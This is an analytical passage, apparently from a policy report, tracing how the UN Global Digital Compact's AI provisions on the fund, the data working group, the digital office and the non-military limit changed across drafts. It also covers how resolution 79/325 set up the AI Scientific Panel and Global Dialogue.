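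Governments have continued to ask for this kind of help. They again encouraged partnerships, training and support for smaller businesses in a later UN document on digital development, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Member States Pledge to Narrow Digital Divides, Strengthen AI Safeguards*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the Dialogue in July 2026, where the gap in AI capacity was a recurring theme. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the co-chairs stressed the need to go beyond access, so that developing countries could develop and govern AI themselves. A country that can only rent a foreign model has access but little influence over which languages the model handles well or which uses its developer allows.

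### The global fund

The fund has the best-documented history of the five, because the co-facilitators weakened it in stages and then partly restored it.

| Text | What states asked of the Secretary-General | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development | Target of $100 million | Launch in 2025 |
| Rev. 1, 15 May | Establish the same fund | $100 million to begin with | Launch in 2025 |
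| Rev. 2, 26 June | Establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development | None | Report on progress within 12 months |
| Rev. 3, 11 July | Develop "innovative financing options" | None | Present them by September 2025 |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of the Advisory Body's fund proposal | None | Present them by September 2025 |

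Under the zero draft, the fund would support better data sets, computing capacity, training, and the use of AI for the SDGs, with voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. Rev. 1 was slightly more ambitious because it made the $100 million an "initial" amount instead of a target. In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators dropped the sum and the launch date, a change Digital Watch described as lighter language. Guterres would still have had to set up a fund, but it could have opened with very little money.

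Rev. 3 dropped the fund itself. In it, states only "invite" the Secretary-General to develop options, rather than making a request as before. The preceding sentence also changed, from encouraging "public and private investment" in AI capacity in Rev. 2 to looking "particularly" to the private sector and philanthropy in Rev. 3.

The adopted paragraph 63 partly reversed the earlier weakening. It used the verb "request" again, and Guterres had to consult potential contributors and take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a "Global Fund on AI", though he could still propose something else. The financing options had to be "voluntary", so governments would not be compelled to contribute, and "complementary" to existing UN funds, presumably so that a new fund would not compete with them for the same donations.

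The co-facilitators most probably made these changes in Rev. 4, after governments had rejected Rev. 3. The wording looks like a compromise between developing countries that wanted a fund and donors that did not want to promise one, although nobody has published the proposals behind it. The wording allowed both sides to keep their positions. In October 2024 the European Union still treated a fund as optional, and Cuba still pressed for one.

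Paragraph 63 seems to be the only place in the Compact that mentions the Advisory Body. The zero draft and Rev. 1 did not mention it. The negotiators evidently knew about the recommendation, probably from the leaked report, but they did not need it for the idea of a fund, because the co-facilitators had proposed one on 1 April. The Advisory Body was already at work by then and may have been discussing a fund in private, but nothing in the public record suggests that the negotiators were following its report.

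### The Secretary-General's financing options

Guterres submitted his answer on 2 July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He kept the fund, with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, 10 to 30 times the amount in the zero draft.

The case for the fund rests on a classification of countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries develop their own advanced models. Private investors and lenders have little reason to put money into the lowest tiers, where they would take large risks for small returns. The fund would therefore pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and links to other countries. Guterres expected it to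 move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Strategies alone would be a large task, since 59 per cent of UN member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had none in 2024.

The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands, and Guterres expected most of the first recipients to come from these groups. If the fund divided $100 million equally among all 92, each would receive about $1.1 million. With $1 billion to $3 billion, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. The zero draft's smaller fund was easier to launch but less likely to change much, because each country's share might pay for a strategy and some training but not much computing equipment.

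Guterres proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion although much larger sums had already been announced. A summit in early 2025 had resolved to create a $60 billion fund for Africa, and the European Union had announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres said that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from, and that much of it was for particular countries or regions. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing from any recent initiative. This is a good argument for filling gaps, but a weaker one for a fund of this size, because the report does not explain how Guterres arrived at the amount.

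He was least convincing on how to raise the money. One option was for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require contributions on $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower. The suggested model was a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments made passengers pay that charge, whereas companies could refuse to join the AI scheme or leave it after a bad year.

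Guterres also proposed AI bonds modelled on those that finance vaccines. Governments sign binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, receives the proceeds immediately. AI bonds could raise money for the fund in the same way. This would be more dependable than donations, but some governments would first have to make binding pledges. He suggested debt relief too, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This could help a heavily indebted government, though one struggling to pay its nurses might reasonably want to spend the savings on something else.

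The report contained two cheaper proposals that did not depend on the fund. One was a platform where existing donors would share their plans to avoid paying for the same work twice. The other was a service to match donations in kind, such as computing time or courses, with countries that asked for them. Companies might agree to take little or no profit because the arrangement would bring them new customers and potential recruits. A ministry that builds its first systems on one company's donated computing time could find it expensive to switch later. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* argued that any of these mechanisms would need rules against conflicts of interest. Guterres had partly addressed this by proposing independent assessment of projects and public disclosure of contributions.

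States do not appear to have acted on the report. In paragraph 63, they had asked Guterres only to submit options for the Assembly to consider, which he did about two months before its session ended. The UN's tracker for the paragraph, *Objective 5.9*, has only one milestone, the submission of the report, which it marks as completed. It has none for a decision by states or for money raised.

In February 2026 Guterres was still asking for contributions. Speaking in India, he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). The comparison was accurate, and it showed that he hoped to persuade technology companies. The proposed sum had grown thirtyfold since April 2024, but the draft commitment to set up a fund had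 become a public appeal.

### The data framework

The Advisory Body's sixth recommendation was a global framework for the data that developers use to train AI. It would have set out shared definitions, principles and standards for tracing where training data came from and how developers used it. The nearest provision in the Compact is paragraph 48, in the section on data rather than AI. There, states ask the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body of 43 states, to set up a working group on data governance.

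The group's subject is much wider than AI, covering data governance "at all levels as relevant for development", which could include health records, trade statistics and satellite images. From Rev. 3 on, the text listed basic principles, ways to make national data systems compatible, ways to share the benefits of data, and arrangements for moving data safely across borders as possible recommendations. The group is free to discuss the ownership or origin of training data, but it could complete its task without doing so.

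In his May 2023 policy brief, Guterres proposed a separate "Global Data Compact". The zero draft invited two UN commissions to convene a process to agree definitions and standards for data. Rev. 1 went further and proposed negotiations in the General Assembly towards an international framework, with the aim of consensus by 2030. Rev. 2 delayed those negotiations and referred to looser "arrangements". Rev. 3 replaced the negotiations with the working group.

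The working group first appeared nine days after the Advisory Body's report leaked, but the leak is unlikely to be the reason. In Rev. 2, states had already looked forward to the results of a dialogue on data principles at the same Commission, so the co-facilitators were building on work they knew about. The group was also less ambitious than the plan it replaced, and the leaked recommendation would have been a reason to keep that plan. The two proposals were probably separate responses to the same problem.

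The Commission set up the group in 2025, with both government and non-government members. States asked it to report to the General Assembly by the 81st session, which runs until September 2027. Its recommendations will not be binding, and in the Compact states promise only to continue their discussions in the UN afterwards.

### The AI office

The Advisory Body wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to serve as the "glue" between its other six proposals. In paragraph 72 of the Compact, states instead request a proposal for an office that would coordinate all the UN's work on digital technology, including AI, and absorb the existing office of the technology envoy.

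This idea was also in the zero draft, where states recommended that the Assembly create a "dedicated office" for digital and emerging technology, with a presence in Geneva. Rev. 2 would have committed them to "establishing an office" that was "lean". The co-facilitators removed that commitment in Rev. 3. They also required Guterres to consult member states before making his proposal and to explain how the office's mandate would be renewed. Governments could then examine the plan before it took effect and reconsider the office later. The wording did not change again.

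The American delegate was therefore right to say in October 2024 that nothing in the Compact mandated a new office. But by early 2025 Guterres was presenting the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as part of his plans to help developing countries use AI, according to IISD's *In a Message of Hope, UN Secretary-General Outlines Priorities for 2025*. The office leads the follow-up to paragraph 63 and is central to supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. In practice, it does much of what the Advisory Body had wanted an AI office to do.

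Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that the office had secured only a handful of posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding. The publication also called for clear and consistent rules for vetting donors. Without them, a company that sells AI to governments could help pay the staff who prepare meetings about how governments should regulate AI.

The two proposals probably overlap because the envoy's staff worked on both texts. The staff knew from experience how little UN agencies coordinated, and they had an interest in making their temporary office permanent. If they argued for a central office in both processes, each text could have come to propose one without copying the other.

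### All seven recommendations compared

The zero draft touched on all seven subjects more than five months before the Advisory Body published its final report. Some of this overlap may be coincidence, since any list of proposals on AI governance in 2024 would probably have included standards and training. A complete match is harder to explain as coincidence, and the most likely link is the envoy's staff. A similar provision in the adopted Compact is therefore not enough to show that states followed the report.

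The last column of the table compares the Advisory Body's recommendations with what states agreed to. "Weaker commitment" means states addressed the same need but did not promise the recommended institution. "Counterpart from another source" means the Compact contains a related institution with a wider subject and a separate drafting history. The Compact addresses all seven subjects but does not include the exchange, the network or the fund as institutions.

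| Recommendation | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted Compact | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Panel with six-monthly reports | Commitment to establish the Panel (56(a)) | A Panel of 40 experts | New body |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Annual dialogue among experts | Commitment to initiate the Dialogue (56(b)) | First session in July 2026 | New body, in the form of a recurring meeting |
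| 3. Standards exchange | Call on standards bodies to collaborate | Similar call (58) | Database run by ITU; summit in Seoul | Weaker commitment |
| 4. Capacity development network | Partnerships and named UN programmes | Partnerships and unnamed existing mechanisms (60 to 62) | Network supported by the UN Secretariat | Weaker commitment |
| 5. Global fund | Fund of $100 million | Request for voluntary financing options (63) | Proposal for $1 billion to $3 billion; no sign of a decision by states | Weaker commitment |
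| 6. AI data framework | Process to agree data definitions and standards | Working group on data governance (48) | Group set up in 2025; report due by September 2027 | Counterpart from another source |
| 7. AI office | Office for digital and emerging technology | Request for a proposal for a digital office (72) | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Counterpart from another source |

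## The conditions set for both bodies and the procedure for completing them

Some of the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue appear outside paragraph 56. Paragraph 4 excludes military affairs from the work of both bodies, paragraphs 54 and 55 describe the UN's place in AI governance, and paragraph 57 sets out how states would finish designing them.

### How the non-military limit moved to paragraph 4

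The United Nations zero draft applied the non-military limit to only one task, the dialogue's promotion of standards on "non-military AI safety". It placed no similar limit on the Panel. The co-facilitators dropped the standards task in Rev. 1, which also removed the word "non-military" from the text.

The phrase "non-military domain" appeared in four passages of Rev. 2. Three concerned cybersecurity skills and standards. The fourth, in the United Nations text, recognised existing efforts to advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. It came shortly before the Panel clause but did not limit that clause, so a Panel set up under Rev. 2 could arguably have assessed the risks of autonomous weapons.

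In Rev. 3, the co-facilitators moved the limit to paragraph 4, which applied it to the whole Compact. They also replaced the word "cybersecurity" in the three passages with language about the "safe, secure and resilient functioning" of digital systems. Some governments were probably at least as worried about cyber operations as about AI, and states already discussed cyber operations in a separate UN process. The new limit very likely also explains why the reference to international humanitarian law lasted for only one draft, since the law of war has little relevance to a text confined to civilian technology.

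### What the limit excludes

The limit clearly excludes autonomous weapons. States deal with military AI elsewhere, for example in the Geneva talks on such weapons and in a December 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

Dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to classify. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an army break into another network. The limit applies to domains rather than technologies, so the Panel can presumably assess what such a model can do and what harm it might cause civilians, but it could not study how armed forces use the model. A government might still object to a chapter on AI-assisted cyberattacks if many of the suspected attackers were military units.

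It is also unclear how far the limit covers national security. Police, border guards and many intelligence agencies are civilian bodies, so on an ordinary reading their use of facial recognition falls within the Compact. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes". States did not write a similar exemption into the Compact, which supports the narrower reading of the limit.

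On the ICANN mailing list where Alexander had circulated Rev. 4, Kiki Fong Lim asked whether the military domain included national security interests, defence intelligence or the use of troops against civilians during unrest, and whether governments could set the Compact's principles aside in that domain. Anna Karakhanyan of AMNIC, the Armenian domain registry, repeated the questions after seeing the text of 6 September. Nobody in the thread could point to a definition. Governments probably can set the principles aside in the military domain, but their treaty obligations on human rights and the conduct of war still apply, whatever the Compact covers.

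States tightened the non-military limit in 2025 without defining it. Rev. 2 of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution only recalled that the Compact was non-military. Three weeks later, Rev. 3 applied the limit to the new resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Rev. 4 extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the adopted resolution has the same wording. Without this extension, the Panel might have argued that a non-military resolution still let it choose to write about military drones.

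Under the final wording, the activities of both bodies also "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". "Purposes" is a better test than "domain" for dual-use systems because it depends on how someone uses the system. However, a strict reading of "do not refer to" could stop the Panel from mentioning that a civilian model has military uses.

### The UN's role in AI governance

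The co-facilitators changed both the description of the UN's role and the aims that states would pursue through it in every revision up to Rev. 3.

| Text | The UN's role in governance | Efforts that the work should complement | Aim for national approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "Central", in supporting it | National and industry | Interoperability; harmonised norms, safety standards and risk management |
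| Rev. 1, 15 May | "Vital", in supporting and facilitating it | International, regional, national and industry | Compatible approaches; interoperable norms, safety standards and risk management |
| Rev. 2, 26 June | "Critical", in enabling and supporting it | International, regional, national and multi-stakeholder | As in Rev. 1 |
| Rev. 3, 11 July, and adopted text | "Important", in shaping, enabling and supporting it | As in Rev. 2 | Interoperable and compatible approaches, through shared best practices and common understanding |

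"Central" implies that other forums are secondary. "Vital" and "critical" imply that governance would fail without the UN, while "important" allows for other important organisations. Governments that already worked on AI through the G7 or the OECD had an obvious reason to prefer "important". The weakening was specific to AI. Digital Watch noted that Rev. 2 also changed the UN from an "indispensable" to a "critical" platform for digital cooperation in general, but Rev. 3 kept "critical" there.

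Although the adjective became weaker, the verbs became stronger, from the UN only supporting AI governance in the zero draft to helping to shape it by Rev. 3. This looks like a compromise between governments that wanted the UN to lead and those that did not, although no public record confirms it. Helping to shape governance still does not give the UN power to make rules.

The requirement to complement other work also became more prominent. In the zero draft, states had a unique opportunity to "establish the foundations" for international governance of AI, which suggested that little existed. In Rev. 1, they would "advance" that governance in ways that complemented other efforts, and the list of these efforts grew to include international and regional ones. Like the rest of paragraph 55, the requirement bears on the Panel and the Dialogue, which states promised as ways to achieve the paragraph's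 aims.

A government could cite this wording to object to a Panel project that repeated an OECD assessment. But overlap alone does not breach the requirement, since two studies of the same risk can complement each other if they use different evidence or serve different readers. States did not appoint anyone to judge such disputes or repeat the requirement in the 2025 resolution.

In paragraph 50, states set a further condition by calling for the "full and equal representation of all countries" in AI governance. Rev. 1 had "participation" instead of "representation". The Dialogue can meet this condition by admitting every government. The Panel is too small to seat experts from all 193 countries, so there the phrase can only support choosing members from a wide range of countries.

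### From harmonised norms to best practices

The last column of the table shows a larger retreat. Suppose several countries want developers to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the countries' norms are harmonised, they all require the same test. If their norms are interoperable, the tests may differ, but one country can accept a result from another, so the developer does not have to start again. Sharing best practices means only that regulators tell each other how they test.

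Under the zero draft, effective governance "should promote" harmonisation. From Rev. 1 of the United Nations text onward, states said "we will" support the listed aims, which was a firmer commitment to do something less demanding.

The retreat limited what supporters of common rules could ask for in 2025. They could cite the Compact to support comparing national approaches, and the resolution lists both "interoperability and compatibility" and best practices among the Dialogue's subjects. But they had no agreed wording to support a Dialogue that would write safety standards.

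### Paragraph 57, step by step

The procedure in paragraph 57 has three steps:

1. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-facilitators during the 79th session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
2. The co-facilitators identify the terms of reference and modalities through negotiations among states and consultations with other stakeholders.
3. The Assembly adopts the result.

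Only the appointment had to take place during the 79th session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The paragraph sets no deadline for the negotiations, so states could have finished them in 2026 or later, and it contains no fallback in case they failed to agree. It also does not require consensus, so a majority could have adopted the terms over the objections of a few governments.

| Text | Co-facilitators | Who takes part before adoption | What the second negotiation covers |
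|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | No rule on their countries | Co-facilitators, in consultation with stakeholders | Establishment and functioning of the Panel; modalities for the dialogue |
| Rev. 1 | No rule on their countries | Co-facilitators, in consultation with states and other stakeholders | Establishment and functioning of the Panel; modalities for the Contact Group |
| Rev. 2 | No rule on their countries | As in Rev. 1 | "Composition, functioning and review" of both bodies |
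| Rev. 3 and adopted text | One from a developed and one from a developing country | States negotiate; co-facilitators consult other stakeholders | "Establishment and functioning" of both bodies |

Read literally, the zero draft gave states no part in the work between the appointment and the final adoption. The co-facilitators probably assumed that states would negotiate. Rev. 1 and Rev. 2 listed states and other stakeholders together as people to consult, which suggested that companies and campaigners would have a more equal role than they could expect in a General Assembly process. Rev. 3 explicitly separated the two groups, with an "intergovernmental process" for states and "consultations" for everyone else. It set no minimum number of consultation meetings and no duty to respond to what people said in them.

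The rule that one co-facilitator must come from a developed country and one from a developing country originated in another part of the Compact. In Rev. 1 and Rev. 2, it applied to planned negotiations on data governance. Rev. 3 dropped those negotiations, and the rule reappeared in the AI paragraph. It gave both groups of countries a reason to trust the drafting, since neither would lead it alone.

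Rev. 2 was the only draft to mention composition and review. "Composition" would have required negotiators to settle who sat on the Panel, and "review" to decide how states would later examine whether the bodies worked. Dropping these words did little practical harm, because "terms of reference and modalities" is broad enough to include both subjects. The return of "establishment" in the adopted text mattered more, because it left the creation of the bodies to the second negotiation. Under Rev. 2, a government could have argued that the Compact itself created them and that only their design remained.

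### Were the bodies created in 2024 or 2025?

Accounts differ on when the two bodies were created. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* reports that member states "formally agreed" to create them in September 2024. The Panel's UN web page gives the date as 26 August 2025 and says the Panel "builds directly on" the Compact.

The preamble of the 2025 resolution seems to support the earlier date, since it uses "decided to establish" where the Compact has only "commit". The phrase was in Rev. 2 of the 2025 drafts, issued on 4 June, and stayed in every later version. The Compact's zero draft distinguishes between the two verbs. In it, states "commit" to set up the AI bodies but "decide" to convene a high-level meeting to review the Compact.

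The resolution's operative paragraphs contain the UN General Assembly's decisions. In paragraphs 1 and 4, the Assembly "establishes" the Panel and the Dialogue, which shows that neither existed before. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the Panel had no members, no term of office and no rules for choosing members.

The preamble does not contradict this, since the Assembly could decide to create a body one year and create it the next. The negotiators made one small concession to the earlier promise by changing "a" multidisciplinary Panel in Rev. 4 to "the" multidisciplinary Panel in the adopted text, meaning the one that states had already promised.

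Official statements added to the confusion. The UN press report of the August meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, says the Assembly "pledged to establish" the Panel that day, which would have accurately described the Compact. In the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025), Guterres praises the Assembly's "decision to establish" the two bodies, nearly the same words states had just used for the events of 2024. The most accurate summary is that states promised the bodies on 22 September 2024 and created them on 26 August 2025.

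### What the commitment obliged states to do

The commitment was political, so no state could have taken another to court for opposing the Panel in 2025, and the Assembly could have replaced the promise with a different resolution. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued in 1955 that a state must at least consider an Assembly recommendation in good faith. Even if that duty applies to a promise like this one, a government can meet it by considering the Panel in good faith and then voting against it.

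Donald Trump took office as US president on 20 January 2025, three days after the first consultation on the two bodies. His administration had no legal duty to support the Panel that its predecessor had promised, and the other governments had to hope that it would not object.

The request in paragraph 57 was stronger because it concerned the UN's own work. The President of the Assembly serves the Assembly and had no good reason to refuse to appoint co-facilitators. So although the promise to create the bodies was not legally enforceable, the process for creating them was almost certain to start. After that, a government that wanted to stop it had to object openly to a text or call for a vote.

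The word "establishes" gave the Panel a mandate within the UN from August 2025, and the Secretary-General had instructions to find candidates and support the work. Governments still have no duty to nominate experts, attend the Dialogue, give money or share information about AI systems.

### How Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks

The Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, announced the co-facilitators on 8 November 2024, less than seven weeks after states adopted the Compact. According to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*, he chose the permanent representatives of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández. Costa Rica was the developing country, although it belongs to the OECD as well as the G77. The two ambassadors wrote in a letter of 2 December (United Nations, 2024) that Yang had asked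 them to ensure the "meaningful engagement" of stakeholders.

After the first consultation in January 2025, the co-facilitators took written submissions from organisations between 1 and 21 February and issued papers outlining possible elements at the end of the month. They met states once more before issuing the 2025 zero draft in March. Most of the detailed bargaining, on that draft and its first two revisions, took place between 1 April and 11 June.

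The United Nations calendar lists about a dozen meetings for states but only two for stakeholders, a consultation on 18 February and an "information session" on 2 April. It lists no stakeholder meetings after the co-facilitators began revising the text in May. The drafts were public, however, so outside groups could follow the changes and lobby their own governments. In July 2024, they had depended on leaked copies of the Compact's third revision.

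On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated Rev. 4 and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Governments had about a day at most to clear what their letter called the "final draft", much less than the two working days they had for Rev. 3 of the Compact.

The public record does not show whether any government broke the silence, but the adopted resolution differs from Rev. 4 in several places, so the talks must have continued. The main differences are in paragraph 3, on choosing the Panel's members, and paragraph 8, on what should follow from the Dialogue. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identifies paragraph 8 as the main change between Rev. 3 and Rev. 4. Negotiators therefore rewrote that paragraph at least twice in the last two months of talks, so it was probably the hardest point to settle.

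The G77 very likely had a part in these late changes. In its statement at the adoption, the group said its priorities included a meaningful role in nominations and "a clear outcome for the dialogue", the subjects of the two paragraphs (Group of 77, 2025). It also said it had shown "considerable flexibility" over eight months, with Kenya negotiating on its behalf.

On 19 August, Yang wrote to governments about the draft resolution, according to the UN list of his letters. He submitted the text himself, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue, so no single government or group sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it a week later, about two weeks before the session ended.

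No country called for a vote on the AI resolution, so it passed by consensus. The United States let it pass even though, at the same meeting, it forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Speaking for the European Union, Denmark's delegate called the consensus a "strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant to fast-changing technology.

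## The questions left open and how the 2025 resolution answered them

When the second negotiation opened in January 2025, governments had promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue but had written very few rules for either. They still had to decide who would choose the Panel's members, what the Dialogue would produce and who would pay for both. The UN General Assembly answered these questions in the twelve paragraphs of resolution 79/325. The table compares its answers with the guidance in the Compact.

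| Question | Guidance in the Compact | Answer in the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: size | None | 40 members |
| Panel: nomination | None | An open call with published criteria, and "due consideration" for states' nominees |
| Panel: appointment | None | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Panel: balance of members | "Balanced geographic representation"; several disciplines | Geographic and gender balance; an interdisciplinary perspective; no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation |
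| Panel: term | None | Three years, with no rule on reappointment |
| Panel: conflicts of interest | The Panel must be independent | Candidates must disclose all conflicts, and members must keep doing so; no UN employees |
| Panel: frequency of reports | "Assessments", with no interval | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs; updates to the Assembly up to twice a year |
| Panel: approval of reports | The Panel must be independent | No provision for outside approval; the Co-Chairs hear states' views in the Assembly |
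| Panel: policy recommendations | None | Reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Dialogue: frequency | None | Every year, for up to two days |
| Dialogue: place | In the margins of existing UN meetings | Geneva and New York in turn, alongside AI for Good in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in 2027 |
| Dialogue: chairing | None | Two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
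| Dialogue: stakeholders | It must involve "all relevant stakeholders" | A multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments |
| Dialogue: outcome | None | A Co-Chairs' summary each year; in the second cycle, talks among states on "common understandings" |
| Both: secretariat | None | Support from existing UN staff |
| Both: money | None | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, with the contributions made public |
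| Both: review | A review of the whole Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session | The Assembly "may" decide at that review whether their terms of reference continue |
| Both: link between them | None | The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue |

The Compact gave no guidance on 11 of these 18 questions, although it may have indirectly influenced the answer to one. Paragraph 57 required one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country, and in 2025 states used the same pairing for the Co-Chairs of both bodies.

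### How far the Compact limited the negotiators

In early 2025, governments and outside groups treated the Compact as a minimum and asked for much more. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators' summary of the first consultations, listed horizon-scanning and early warnings among the Panel's tasks, although both had been dropped from the Compact's drafts in 2024. It also described "capability" assessments as part of the 2024 mandate, but paragraph 56(a) covers only impact, risk and opportunity.

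The resolution includes none of these additions. The Panel's assessments cover "opportunities, risks and impacts", the Compact's three subjects in a different order, and must be based on existing research. Ideas deleted in 2024 could still be revived, but when delegations could not agree on a longer list, the Compact's list was an obvious one to settle on.

Outside groups went further. *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, a submission to the co-facilitators from ECNL and Global Partners Digital, proposed a Panel of 50 to 100 people that would develop benchmarks for testing AI systems and guidelines for assessing their effects on human rights. It also proposed that the Dialogue identify uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, such as social scoring and predictive policing. The Compact neither required nor clearly forbade any of this.

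ECNL and Global Partners Digital relied more on the Advisory Body than on the Compact for the design of the reports. They took its proposed annual report and quarterly digests as a possible starting point and suggested what each might contain. So the Advisory Body's proposals were still in use in the second negotiation, even where states had left them out of the Compact. The submission was closest to the Compact on scientific disagreement. The two organisations wanted the Panel not to work towards consensus and to be open about where experts disagree, which fits a mandate to promote "scientific understanding".

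By June 2025 the argument was about specific drafts of the resolution. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, Rev. 1 would have let an independent committee of 20 appoint the Panel. States would have nominated ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other ten. Rev. 2 dropped the committee and gave the power of appointment to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called Rev. 2 a "clear regression" and warned that the Panel and the Dialogue could fall short of their "original mandate".

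The Compact does not mention appointments, so it gave only weak support to the complaint about them. Critics had to argue from the word "independent", and a government could reply that scientists can be independent whoever appoints them. Global Partners Digital also objected that Rev. 2 reduced the role of stakeholders in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment. The Compact gave this objection more support, since it requires the Dialogue to involve stakeholders, but the draft was less restrictive than the criticism suggests, because it provided for a multi-stakeholder plenary and reserved only one segment of it for governments.

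The Compact had already settled a third question, whether the two bodies would cover military AI. Global Partners Digital feared that limiting them to non-military AI would exclude many systems that also have civilian uses. But states had applied that limit to the whole Compact in 2024, so nobody could cite the Compact to support a wider mandate.

Developing countries had a different objection. Global Partners Digital reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The Compact was useful to them because paragraph 55 promises such help. The next draft, the UN General Assembly's Rev. 3, came out a week later and partly addressed their objection. In Rev. 2, the Dialogue's second subject was only "capacity gaps". Rev. 3 added access to AI applications, high-performance computing and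 related skills. It also included a new paragraph on how the Panel and the Dialogue would contribute to UN agencies' work on AI capacity.

### From "balanced geographic representation" to a limit of two

Paragraph 56(a) of the Compact required "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel but set no formula. Rev. 2 of the General Assembly's 2025 draft resolution left the phrase out of the sentence creating the Panel, but still listed geographic balance as one of several criteria for choosing members. Rev. 3 restored the phrase word for word and added a limit of two members per nationality. Rev. 4 replaced that limit with one on members from the same affiliation, meaning the same employer or institution. The adopted resolution has both limits, so no country, company or university can have more than two members.

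The limits prevent one country from dominating the Panel but do not guarantee balance between regions. With two members allowed per country, 20 countries can fill all 40 seats, so the 29 states of the Western group could have filled the whole Panel without breaking the nationality limit. Regional balance depends on the Secretary-General's judgment and on whether the Assembly accepts his list.

Guterres had more than 2,600 candidates to choose from, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selection covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five UN regions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two members each from the United States and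 Germany, the most the resolution allows, and others from countries such as Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

The Compact's wording limited the options but did not require this result. It ruled out choosing the Panel for scientific reputation alone, but fixed quotas for each region, or a limit of three members per country, would have satisfied it equally well.

### From "in the margins" to Geneva and New York

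The Compact had more influence on where the Dialogue meets. Paragraph 56(b) placed it in the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings, and the co-facilitators repeated those words almost exactly in February 2025. They added that it should meet at least once a year, including at events in New York and Geneva. States then chose AI for Good in Geneva for 2026 and the science and technology forum in New York for 2027.

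ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to meet within the IGF or alongside it, because the IGF gives non-government participants a large role. They also wanted to avoid the General Assembly's rules of procedure, which restrict that role. The Compact ruled out a separate conference, but it would have allowed this option because the IGF is an existing UN meeting. States picked other events, which the Compact permitted but did not require.

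The first session was a test of how much the phrase "in the margins" limits the size of a meeting. The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, a Geneva exhibition centre. Tanner and colleagues give the dates of AI for Good as 7 to 10 July and those of the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, another UN digital meeting, as 6 to 10 July. The resolution called for "back-to-back" meetings, but the Dialogue overlapped with both. Holding the meetings together saves a small delegation the cost of a second trip, though one official may have to attend two meetings at the same time.

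States had avoided the cost of a stand-alone conference, but the Dialogue was about as large as one. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an article by the EU's diplomatic service, reports more than 4,200 participants. Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

### How the Panel's report returned to the Dialogue

In 2024 states removed the words that would have let the Panel's work inform the Dialogue. Within six months, in February 2025, the co-facilitators restored the connection. They wrote that the Panel would publish its assessments before the Dialogue and that these would inform the discussions. They also proposed that the Dialogue could suggest subjects for the Panel to assess.

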